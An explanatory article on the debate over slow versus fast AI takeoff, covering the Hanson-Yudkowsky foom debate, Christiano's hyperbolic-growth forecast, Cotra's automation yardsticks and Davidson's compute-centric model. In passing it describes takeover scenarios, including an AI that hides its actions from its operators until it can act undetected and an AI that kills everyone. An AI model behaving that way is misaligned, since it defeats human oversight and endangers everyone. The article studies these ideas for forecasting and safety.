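# Slow and fast AI takeoff: how both camps came to expect rapid acceleration once AI research is automated

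## What slow, fast, continuous and discontinuous takeoff mean

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. People have argued for about two decades over what it will look like. One camp, the gradualists, expects a continuous takeoff, in which every very capable system follows slightly less capable ones that already have large effects on the world. The other camp, the discontinuity theorists, expects a jump, in which some system far exceeds its predecessors in ability or impact. Most writers call these views "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff". The labels have caused much confusion, because many gradualists also expect very rapid change once AI systems do AI research themselves.

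### From Good's machine to the 2008 debate

Both camps start from an idea of the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

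The argument leaves open how much each generation of machines improves on the last, how long each takes to build, and whether machines just short of ultraintelligence would already speed things up. The gap between generations could be ten years or one day.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the fast reading of Good's paragraph, which opens his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The mathematician Häggström (2013) summarised the scenario as one in which an AI that is better than people at building AIs quickly makes a smarter one, and the process repeats until, within perhaps weeks or even hours, there is an AI that can take over the world. Yudkowsky defended this view in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which gave the scenario its nickname, "foom".

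*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints Yudkowsky's argument that an AI able to understand and rewrite its own design would differ from earlier sources of progress, because no part of it would stay fixed and each gain would feed back into the process that makes gains. Natural selection improved living things for billions of years while the process of selection itself hardly changed. People then improved their tools and sciences, but with the same brains the first farmers had. Progress sped up in both cases even though the process or brain producing it stayed nearly constant. Yudkowsky also addressed the objection that each further step might take exponentially more effort. He answered that natural selection had acted on the human lineage with roughly constant force and had not needed exponentially more time for each increment. He conceded that all this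 was reasoning by analogy.

Hanson read the history differently. He thought that if changes to the process of improvement itself drove growth, the arrival of human culture should have mattered far more than later events. Yet humans, farming and industry seemed to him to have raised growth rates by similar amounts. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and it did little to help them grow crops. He also thought that a system able to change its own design might not know how to change it usefully.

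Later that year Hanson argued the point again using an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to secretly use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come close to trying this in the 1960s. His team foresaw much of modern computing but displaced nobody. Hanson explained that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that a large community of builders and users usually supplies them. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, whereas the one that produced human brains had been strong enough for humans to take over the world.

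Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in large part about whether one small team or one machine could leave everyone else behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents their dispute roughly as one between slow and fast, with Hanson expecting a change spread over decades like the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson had also extrapolated from past growth transitions, and Yudkowsky complained that this implied an economy doubling every month, or growing about four-thousandfold in a year, regardless of which invention came next.

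Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. According to Astral Codex Ten, the leading advocate of gradualism then became Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Christiano was a gradualist only by comparison, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed directly in September 2021, and *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes their exchange as "soft takeoff" against "hard takeoff".

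### Date, length, smoothness and prior change

"Slow" and "fast" combine four things that can vary separately. The first is the date takeoff starts, which forecasters usually discuss as "timelines". The second is how long takeoff lasts in calendar time, measured between whichever start and end points an author picks. The third is how smooth the curve is between those points. The fourth is the state of the world just before the most capable systems exist. Weaker AI may already have remade the economy by then, or daily life may look much as it did a few years earlier.

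A smooth curve can still be steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

Whether takeoff looks smooth also depends on what one plots. In another of Astral Codex Ten's illustrations, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same. For this reason, the forecaster Tom Davidson, in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separates capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effect on the world grows over the same period).

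In his essay, parts of which are reproduced in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano writes that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists. This matters a good deal for strategy. If weaker systems transform the world first, governments see the danger coming and researchers can test their safety methods on AIs slightly below human level, though no single actor controls the outcome. If they don't, the safety work has to be ready in advance, without such tests, and whoever builds the first superintelligent system may determine the outcome.

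The labels "slow" and "fast" can mislead, as two hypothetical worlds show. In both, an index of AI's effect on the world is 1 today. In the smooth world, the index doubles every year and passes 1,000 after ten years. In the sudden world, it grows by 10% a year to about 2.6 after ten years, then jumps to 1,000 within a month. The smooth takeoff counts as "slow" under the usual labels because it lasts a decade, while the sudden one lasts a month. Yet the index is higher in the smooth world at every date after the start, up to and including the jump. After five years, it is 32 in the smooth world and 1.6 in the sudden one.

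Christiano made this point under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", and Yudkowsky called it disingenuous. The comparison holds fixed the date when superintelligence comes within reach, but he thinks that date depends on how intelligence scales, which is what they dispute. Yudkowsky and Christiano record that in Yudkowsky's version of the graph, the "slow" line starts a little before the "fast" one peaks and reaches its height later. In the example above, this is like moving the jump from year ten to year six, when the sudden world reaches 1,000 and the smooth one is at 64. So the arithmetic can't settle who is right, and calling a takeoff "slow" doesn't tell us whether it would arrive before or after a sudden one.

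In the 2024 LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon objected to the word "slow". Raemon had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, and suspected that the confusion began because Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one. Raemon weakly expected a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner on average, because each generation of AI would help to build the next, whereas a sharp takeoff suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon worried more that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had time. The post proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements. Raemon's only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was that people would find them too long to use.

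One commenter on Raemon's post, however, had always taken "fast" to mean the slope of the curve, and suggested stating slope and date separately, as rapid or gradual takeoff and soon or late onset. Ordinary usage gives this reading some support. Someone who drives from Los Angeles on Monday reaches New York before someone who flies on Friday, but nobody would say that the car was faster. Still, Raemon seems to be right that people hear "slow" as "late" when the question is "how soon?", as it usually is in conversations about AI.

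### Four yardsticks

Even leaving aside when takeoff will happen, authors measure it between different points. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, describes his scale and says the criteria for whether takeoff has occurred remain ambiguous.

Christiano defined takeoff speed by world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year interval (growth of about 19% a year) before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The definition depends only on the order of these doublings and doesn't limit the total length of the takeoff. If output doubled in four years and then again in the next year, the takeoff would count as slow, although five years is within the range Bostrom calls moderate.

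Davidson returned to calendar time in his 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He measures takeoff from when AI can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do all of them.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, finds both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" too vague to use as end points. In 2026 she proposed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to look at progress in physical technology instead. She takes the average pace of the last twenty years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into one calendar year.

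| Yardstick | From | To | "Slow" and "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Slow: decades or centuries. Moderate: months or years. Fast: minutes to days |
| Christiano | First four-year doubling of world output | First one-year doubling | Slow if the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling; otherwise fast |
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy | AI able to do 100% | A number of years, with no fixed labels |
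| Cotra | AI able to do all the intellectual work of science | No fixed end | Faster the more years of old-pace progress each calendar year contains |

The choice can change the probability of a fast takeoff even when the expected events stay the same. When Davidson applied the same 20% and 100% marks to AI research alone, his probability of a takeoff shorter than three years fell from about 50% to about 30%.

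Christiano's test has a different weakness, which is that it would give no warning in the future Yudkowsky expects. Yudkowsky thinks growth will stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. The test still separates the two men's views, because Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

Cotra's measure shows how much the meaning of "fast" has changed. Even on the fast view she describes, the AI systems' own abilities would improve rapidly but smoothly. The abrupt change would come in physical technology, which is what people outside the AI companies would notice.

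### Automating AI R&D

Davidson's two counts differ because he expects AI to take over AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, before it takes over the rest of the economy. Many forecasters who model what happens next measure the inputs to AI progress in effective compute, which is the physical computing power available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives the example that one arithmetic operation spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Cotra had used the measure in a 2020 report, which converted expected progress in algorithms into equivalent increases in training compute, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

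Since the two factors multiply, an AI that doubled the efficiency of its algorithms would double effective compute without any new chips. Davidson's framework uses this measure on the assumption that AGI will come from improving and scaling up present methods. Someone who expects AGI to come from a new kind of algorithm has little reason to accept effective compute as the right measure.

Cotra considers AI R&D fully automated if the leading AI company's technical progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% after it dismissed its entire technical staff. She admits that the 25% is arbitrary.

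In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she placed this milestone on a longer scale. If every person left farming, output would fall by 100%, today as in the year 1000, because tractors do not drive themselves to the fields. She calls the first point at which the loss would be less than 100% "adequacy", because the machines could then produce something without people. "Parity" comes when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as it already would for a team trying to win as many chess games as possible per dollar. Full automation in her sense lies somewhat past parity.

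The loss from removing the people and the loss from removing the machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. AI can therefore add a lot to research and still be useless on its own. In 2026, Cotra thought that AI R&D was close to adequacy but probably short of it, and that agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. She also doubted that anyone would notice when AI reached it, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just manage it.

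## Christiano's case for gradual change that ends in very fast growth

Cotra's scale assumes that AIs barely able to do research on their own will exist before AIs that do it very well. Gradualists think nearly all technology arrives this way, with poor versions first. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) based a forecast for the whole world economy on this idea. The essay became the usual reference for "slow" takeoff, although it predicts faster growth than any in economic history.

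### A slightly worse AI comes first

A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. This alone doesn't show that the gap between them would be longer than five minutes. Christiano argues for a longer gap based on investors' incentives. Suppose a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because it would have earned six months of enormous profits. The weaker system would fail to appear only if every investor missed this opportunity.

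The rest of the argument depends on the weaker system being nearly as useful. Christiano claims that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If so, the same reasoning applies to the next slightly worse AI, and so on back to today's systems. Incredibly powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

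In a fast takeoff, as Christiano describes it, world economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3%, in a little over two and a half years at 30%, and in about ten weeks at 3,000%. Christiano objects to the idea that growth would skip the 30% stage, but does not dispute that it could reach 3,000%. He expected the whole process to take only a few years, and warned that people could easily fail to prepare in time.

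Christiano spends much of the essay answering particular reasons to expect a jump, usually by arguing that an intermediate AI will come first. One reason is that an AI that can improve itself might race ahead. He replies that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Another is that powerful AI might spread through the economy far faster than today's AI does. He replies that some AI in between will take an intermediate time to spread.

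He treats full automation the same way. Christiano thinks that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will have been improving its output only modestly, so he doesn't expect a jump when the last person leaves. There could be a jump if everything had to wait for that person. If AIs do ninety-nine steps of a project in an hour and a human takes a week over the hundredth, replacing the human makes the project more than a hundred times faster. His reasoning is presumably that with a delay that long, it would have been worth using an AI for the hundredth step much earlier, even if it was somewhat worse than the human.

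### Doubling times that shrink

In the essay, Christiano describes the growth he expects as "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth". The doubling time is fixed in exponential growth but keeps shrinking in hyperbolic growth, because whatever is growing also raises its own growth rate.

Suppose world output starts at 1 and doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. It reaches 2 after eight years, 4 after twelve, 8 after fourteen and 16 after fifteen. The next two doublings take six months and three months. However many doublings follow, the total time stays below sixteen years, so mathematically output becomes infinite at year sixteen. In practice, something would run out before then. With a constant doubling time of eight years, output after sixteen years would be 4.

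This curve has no jumps, and it counts as slow by Christiano's test because the four-year doubling ends in year twelve, before the one-year doubling starts in year fourteen. Yet anyone who waited for the one-year doubling to start before taking AI seriously would have two years left before the curve went vertical. If output went straight from doubling in 25 years to doubling in six months, the takeoff would not count as slow, because output would have grown by only about 12% in the four years before the change.

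World population once seemed to follow a curve of this kind. It barely rose between 2000 BC and 1000 BC but doubled between 1910 and 1960, as the Slate Star Codex essay *1960* points out. The scientist Heinz von Foerster found a hyperbolic equation that fitted population almost perfectly from the Stone Age to his own day. He explained this as a feedback loop in which more people produce more technology, which then supports more people.

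*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that a standard model of this loop may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. The model also probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. These problems weaken the case for predicting explosive growth from the historical trend alone. Christiano's argument about AI is mostly unaffected, because it depends on what happens when machines can do the work that people do, and he could be right about that even if farming societies never grew hyperbolically.

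### Chimpanzees, chain reactions and other thresholds

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed these arguments in 2021, first through Yudkowsky's section-by-section comments on the essay and then live. Besides complaining that the graph of slow and fast takeoff was misleading, Yudkowsky mostly objected to the inference that an AI "nearly as good" would have "nearly as much effect". He granted that a slightly worse AI would, in some sense, come first. He said that an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was certainly one that almost did.

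In a nuclear chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the one before. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. The two factors differ by only a fifth of a per cent, and an engineer would call one pile's design a slightly worse version of the other. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI is like this, so a mediocre version may precede a great one by only a month or an hour.

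An AI's circumstances can also have thresholds, where a small improvement in ability completely changes its behaviour. For example, an AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it is doing does nothing, because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that is certain it can hide everything acts at once.

Yudkowsky's main evidence, however, was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but nowhere near 10% of their impact on the environment. Large discontinuities in technology appear to be rare, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists this difference among the reasons to expect AGI to be an exception. Humans are close to other hominids in evolutionary time, yet vastly more successful in certain ways.

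Christiano had anticipated the example in the essay, where he argued that evolution changes things smoothly on the narrow measure it selects for but can change them very quickly on other measures. It never selected chimpanzees for being useful or for doing science. AI developers will try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky replied that this explains why chimpanzees are useless but not why the step to usefulness was so short. Natural selection added relatively few genes, favoring those that helped with tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other hominids, yet the resulting brain could build nuclear plants. He concluded that some small changes in a mind's design must bring huge gains in generality, and that people building AI could come across one whether or not evolution had selected for generality.

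If evolution wasn't selecting for technology, the human case is weak evidence that AI developers, who are selecting for it, will see a similar jump. But it does show that such jumps are possible, and Christiano's answer can't rule one out. He expects developers to find general ability early, when it is still weak, because they would accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. Yudkowsky found this plausible but saw no reason why such a system, given a hundred times more computing power, should need another five years to become dangerous.

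In the live discussion, Christiano restated his position in terms of speed. He said that if some prototype can improve itself to a world-ending level in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and that system would have done it first. This is a good answer to someone who imagines one clever program overtaking a world that has made no progress of its own, but it assumes that somebody built the earlier system and used it that way.

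### Money, secrets and regulation

Whether somebody would have built it depends on how thoroughly people search for profitable AI. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano thought the jump was smaller than it looked, worth perhaps a few years of progress, and that it happened because Go programming had moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory. A technology is easy to improve when nobody has spent much money on it. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI R&D and $100 billion on hardware R&D, and he expected that spending to rise into the trillions before the end of the process. One laboratory's budget would not buy an AlphaGo-sized lead over an industry that large.

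Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether investment would go to the work that leads to AGI. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", something people could find out but few know. He said Christiano's picture has no secrets left, because everyone can see which path leads to AGI and has already invested in every profitable step along it. Neither the Wright brothers' aircraft nor the first atomic pile came from where most of the money was, and AGI could likewise be a strange prototype on the margins of a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano accepted that his forecast depends on how spending grows. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI R&D spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

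Yudkowsky also expected governments to prevent a four-year doubling. In his view, people could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He suggested that the same company that ends the world might be able to make a true self-driving car, but that regulators would approve it a few years too late. He thought more cleverness would make little difference in such an economy unless it was enough to get around the rules altogether, so world output would stay on trend until an AI could do that.

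Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines as areas where better technology could raise output, and thought some countries would surely build them even if others refused. He also expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year just by taking over existing spending on technology R&D.

The regulatory argument supports a jump in AI's effects on the economy, which could happen even if the technology progressed smoothly. Christiano conceded a version of this argument. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, and then one day changed their minds. But there is little reason to expect such a delay in AI research. The rules that delay vaccines and housing don't govern how an AI company writes its own software, and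 the company has strong reason to use its best tools.

### When AI takes over the research

Christiano forecasts shrinking doubling times for AI research, as he does for the economy. He expects that at some point AI will make the whole field twice as productive, after accounting for all practical bottlenecks. AI might then double the pace again in only six months, and again in three. He also described AI doing all of the AI R&D, with doubling times of twelve, six and three months, a series that would total two years if it continued indefinitely.

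He estimated the length of takeoff starting from when AI's contribution overtakes the human one. If AI output has been growing smoothly, it should be growing at about the same rate as it passes the human level. In 2021 he estimated that AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. The pace of total progress does change fairly quickly at the crossover, because the faster-growing part now makes up most of the total. Christiano compared this to culture overtaking biological evolution, which he thought should happen when culture is as fast as evolution, not when it is already infinitely faster.

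Yudkowsky didn't see how anyone could measure the pace of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested measuring either the computing power needed for a fixed task, which falls as methods improve, or the quality of results for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be interesting to measure but doubted that it mattered much. When Christiano spoke of AI doing all of the AI R&D, Yudkowsky said this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and so doesn't happen.

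That exchange shows the disagreement more clearly than most of the argument about graphs. Both men expected AI to eventually improve itself very rapidly. Christiano expected AI to take over the research gradually, while people were still alive to see the doubling times shrink, but Yudkowsky expected some system to cross a threshold and kill everyone before AI had fully taken over the research.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on, with little success. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would quickly reach some level of revenue below $10 million a year and then double it every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this would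 sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, but was still possible on his own view. This frustrated Christiano, who thought that someone who claims past surprises as vindication should be willing to predict what will happen next. He had a point, since early events give little support to a view that allows almost anything until the last moment, though such a view could still be correct.

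### Christiano's revised odds

Christiano later became less confident that takeoff would be slow by his own definition. He evidently wrote a comment saying so on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a short post about that definition, since the commenter refers to the original forecast as his own. He had previously given a fast takeoff a 30% chance and now gave it "more like a 40-50% chance", with nearly all of that probability in worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. His probability for the kind of sudden jump that he and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had discussed as "teleportation" had continued to fall and was now below 10%.

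The word "fast" covers two forecasts here, and Christiano's odds on them moved in opposite directions. Overall he moved further from Yudkowsky's view, though the rise from 30% to nearly half, seen alone, might suggest he was coming closer to it.

The post he was answering divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part grows much faster, it makes no visible difference until it is about as big as the rest, and then it soon makes up most of the economy. The effect on GDP therefore looks abrupt, even if the technology developed slowly. The post reports difficulty drawing a plausible curve in which output doubles over four years first, and Christiano replied with some arithmetic.

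Suppose human output stays constant at 100 and AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, raising the total from 200 to 400. If AI output grows tenfold every year, this happens much earlier, when AI output grows from 12.5 to 125.

| Year | AI output, tripling | Total | AI output, growing tenfold | Total |
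|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.001 | 100.0 |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.01 | 100.0 |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 1.25 | 101.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 125 | 225 |

If AI output triples each year, the total grows from 101.2 to 200 in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. That is just short of a doubling, but a little growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the total rises by only 12.5% in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast. In general, if AI output multiplies by *g* each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 100/(*g* − 2). The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI output each year.

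In both cases, AI output follows a smooth exponential, with no breakthrough or threshold. Christiano could therefore put nearly even odds on "fast" while thinking a sudden jump unlikely. When he wrote the comment, he believed that the economic output of AI was already more than tripling each year, which on this simple model would mean a fast takeoff.

### How complementarity changes the result

Christiano did not trust the simple model, mainly because people and AI are to some degree complements, not perfect substitutes. Together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone.

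Suppose AI output in the example quadruples every year. With perfect substitution, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is 50 and the total is 150. The total has grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. Complementarity can be added as a bonus equal to the square root of the product of human and AI output. (The formula is only illustrative, but like real complementarity it gives nothing if either side is missing.) The bonus is already about 4.4 when AI output is only 0.2, and the total in successive years is now 105, 110, 121, 148, 221 and 441. The first one-year doubling still comes when AI output goes from 50 to 200, but the total has already more than doubled over the previous four years, so the same AI progress now produces a slow takeoff.

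The bonus matters most at the beginning. While AI is too weak to produce much alone, nearly all its value comes from helping people, which raises output years before AI could replace anyone. Christiano thought that even modest complementarity would slow takeoff significantly. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of it, AI's inability to complete long tasks alone, would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. Another commenter on the post thought complementarity was low enough to ignore in practice, but said he would expect a slow takeoff if he changed his mind about this.

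Christiano expected a few other things to slow takeoff. Factories and computers take time to build, so capital would grow more slowly than AI labour. Doubling the number of researchers would not double the output of research, partly because they also need computers to run experiments. Rapid increases in investment were driving part of AI's growth at the time, and those increases would be hard to sustain once companies were spending hundreds of billions.

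However, AI labour may not spread evenly across the economy. Only a small minority of people work on AI R&D, but most AI systems might, since AI labour is flexible and wages in that field are rising very fast. If half of all AI labour went back into AI R&D, AI progress would speed up significantly once AIs could do the work of millions of people, rather than billions. The acceleration could then start while AI still made up a small part of world output, and there might not be enough time for the four-year doubling. Gradualist reasoning can therefore lead to a takeoff that looks abrupt from outside, because research speeds up before the rest of the economy does.

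Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how much value they assign to AI R&D compared with other intellectual work. If everything were valued by its future returns, the research would count as enormously valuable while it was still going on, and he thought takeoff would probably look slow. Ordinary GDP statistics may well miss that value. He expected wages in AI to be at least ten times the typical level, and perhaps a hundred times, which would narrow the gap between the two measures somewhat.

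Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AGI would earn before it transformed the world. He guessed that the figure was then in the billions of dollars a year, perhaps growing two- to fourfold annually. If it reached tens of trillions first, a slow takeoff by his definition was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend on how one valued speculative investments in AGI. The date matters because revenue that multiplies every year needs time to get large. His most likely date for transformative AI was in the 2030s, and he suspected that people who could not imagine a slow takeoff were mostly picturing takeoff in the 2020s.

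### After human-level AI

In the 2023 podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano what a good world after AGI would look like. Christiano's timelines were then 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He said that unless people coordinated to slow it down, AI development would be a "very fast technological process happening over years".

The researcher Carl Shulman, an earlier guest on the podcast, had described much faster change. In Patel's paraphrase, an intelligence explosion would produce a thousand years of intellectual or social progress in a month or so, about 12,000 times the ordinary pace. Christiano called his own view "perhaps less extreme than Carl's", but added that even he never thought as far as a hundred calendar years ahead. Almost anyone outside this debate would put the two men on the same side. However, someone who plans on a few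 years can hope to observe one generation of AI systems before the next arrives, which a month at Shulman's pace would hardly allow.

Christiano typically pictures more continuity just after human-level AI than these speeds suggest. Groups of people still compete economically and militarily, but AI systems do more and more of the work. For example, someone puts savings into an index fund, and AIs run the companies in the fund and compete with one another. Dangerous new technologies appear in quick succession, and governments restrict access to the equipment or advice needed to use them. In the very long run, he expects something more like a strong world government.

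Christiano was most concerned that AI would advance faster than people could make the decisions it forced on them. He told Patel that people would naturally want several generations to decide whether to hand the world over to machines, but would have only a few years. He therefore wanted developers to build only systems that leave that decision open, such as ones that people would be content to let run a company for them. He thought nobody should be building an AI if the only way to cope with it was to be ready to hand it the world.

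## Davidson's model of the time from 20% to 100% automation

Christiano expected takeoff to last only a few years, but he had not calculated how many. Davidson (2023) agreed with him that takeoff would probably be continuous, and tried to calculate its length in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, the median time from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it is about three years.

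The method divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the additional effective compute developers need to train the more capable AI, and the speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows. AI does more of the research as the distance shrinks, so the speed keeps rising.

### What AI "could automate"

In *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of the full text, Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out why a pipe leaks and deciding what to do next, but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

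Davidson says AI can "readily" automate a task if businesses could profitably fit it into their work within a year of making this a priority, and if there are enough computers to run an AI in place of every person who does the task. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to workers, so AI able to automate 20% of their work could add about $10 trillion a year. Its actual contribution when it reaches 20% might be far smaller, because the definition doesn't require businesses to have replaced anyone yet.

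The 20% starting point is admittedly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might reach it, and 50% was too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and he concluded that AI could not yet readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks.

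Davidson expected adopting the technology to take longer than developing it. He guessed that if AI did what people wanted, businesses would need about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. In the Open Philanthropy report, he also allowed that most of the impact could come late and suddenly if rules and caution kept AI out of most workplaces until a superhuman system got around those barriers.

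### A gap of 10,000 times

Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run in mid-2022, which used about 3 × 10²⁴. He expected better algorithms to reduce the number needed before anyone performed that many. He based this figure on Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, which estimated training requirements from trends in machine learning and from comparisons with the human brain and other biological systems. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's median for AI that transforms the economy was 10³⁵, and Davidson multiplied it by ten because AGI is probably harder to build.

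He then estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would require 10³² operations, a ten-thousandth of the requirement for AGI. He calls this difference the effective FLOP gap (FLOP is short for floating-point operations). Nobody could measure the gap because neither system existed, so he estimated it from several weak pieces of evidence.

One clue to the size of the gap is that AI could not yet do 20% of tasks. The gap therefore had to be smaller than the distance from existing systems to AGI, which was about twelve factors of ten in training compute. (Open Philanthropy's summary gives 7.5, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) Davidson thought that even a system with 300 times as much training compute as the largest existing one would fall short of 20%, which lowered the upper limit to nine factors of ten.

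Davidson used language models to make a rough estimate of the gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size, or about a 90,000-fold increase, might be enough to go from 20% to 100% automation. Extrapolations of the GPT series also suggested that some language tests would take 10,000 times as much compute to master as others, and jobs vary more than language tests do.

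Davidson got a much smaller estimate of the gap from data on human brain size, which suggests that a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain about ten times as large and would add 120 points if the relationship held that far. Davidson called this a heroic extrapolation. He thought 120 points would be enough to go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. A neural network ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be only 100-fold.

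Using AI for part of a job often means reorganising the rest of it. An AI good enough to be used without that reorganisation may be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which would make the gap small. But if AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from ten-second attempts, and the hardest only from month-long attempts, the gap would exceed 100,000-fold. Davidson's best guess was 10,000-fold, and he considered anything from ten-fold to a hundred-million-fold plausible.

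### Money, chips and algorithms

The effective compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's value when it could do about 6% of cognitive tasks, and that all three factors would then grow faster.

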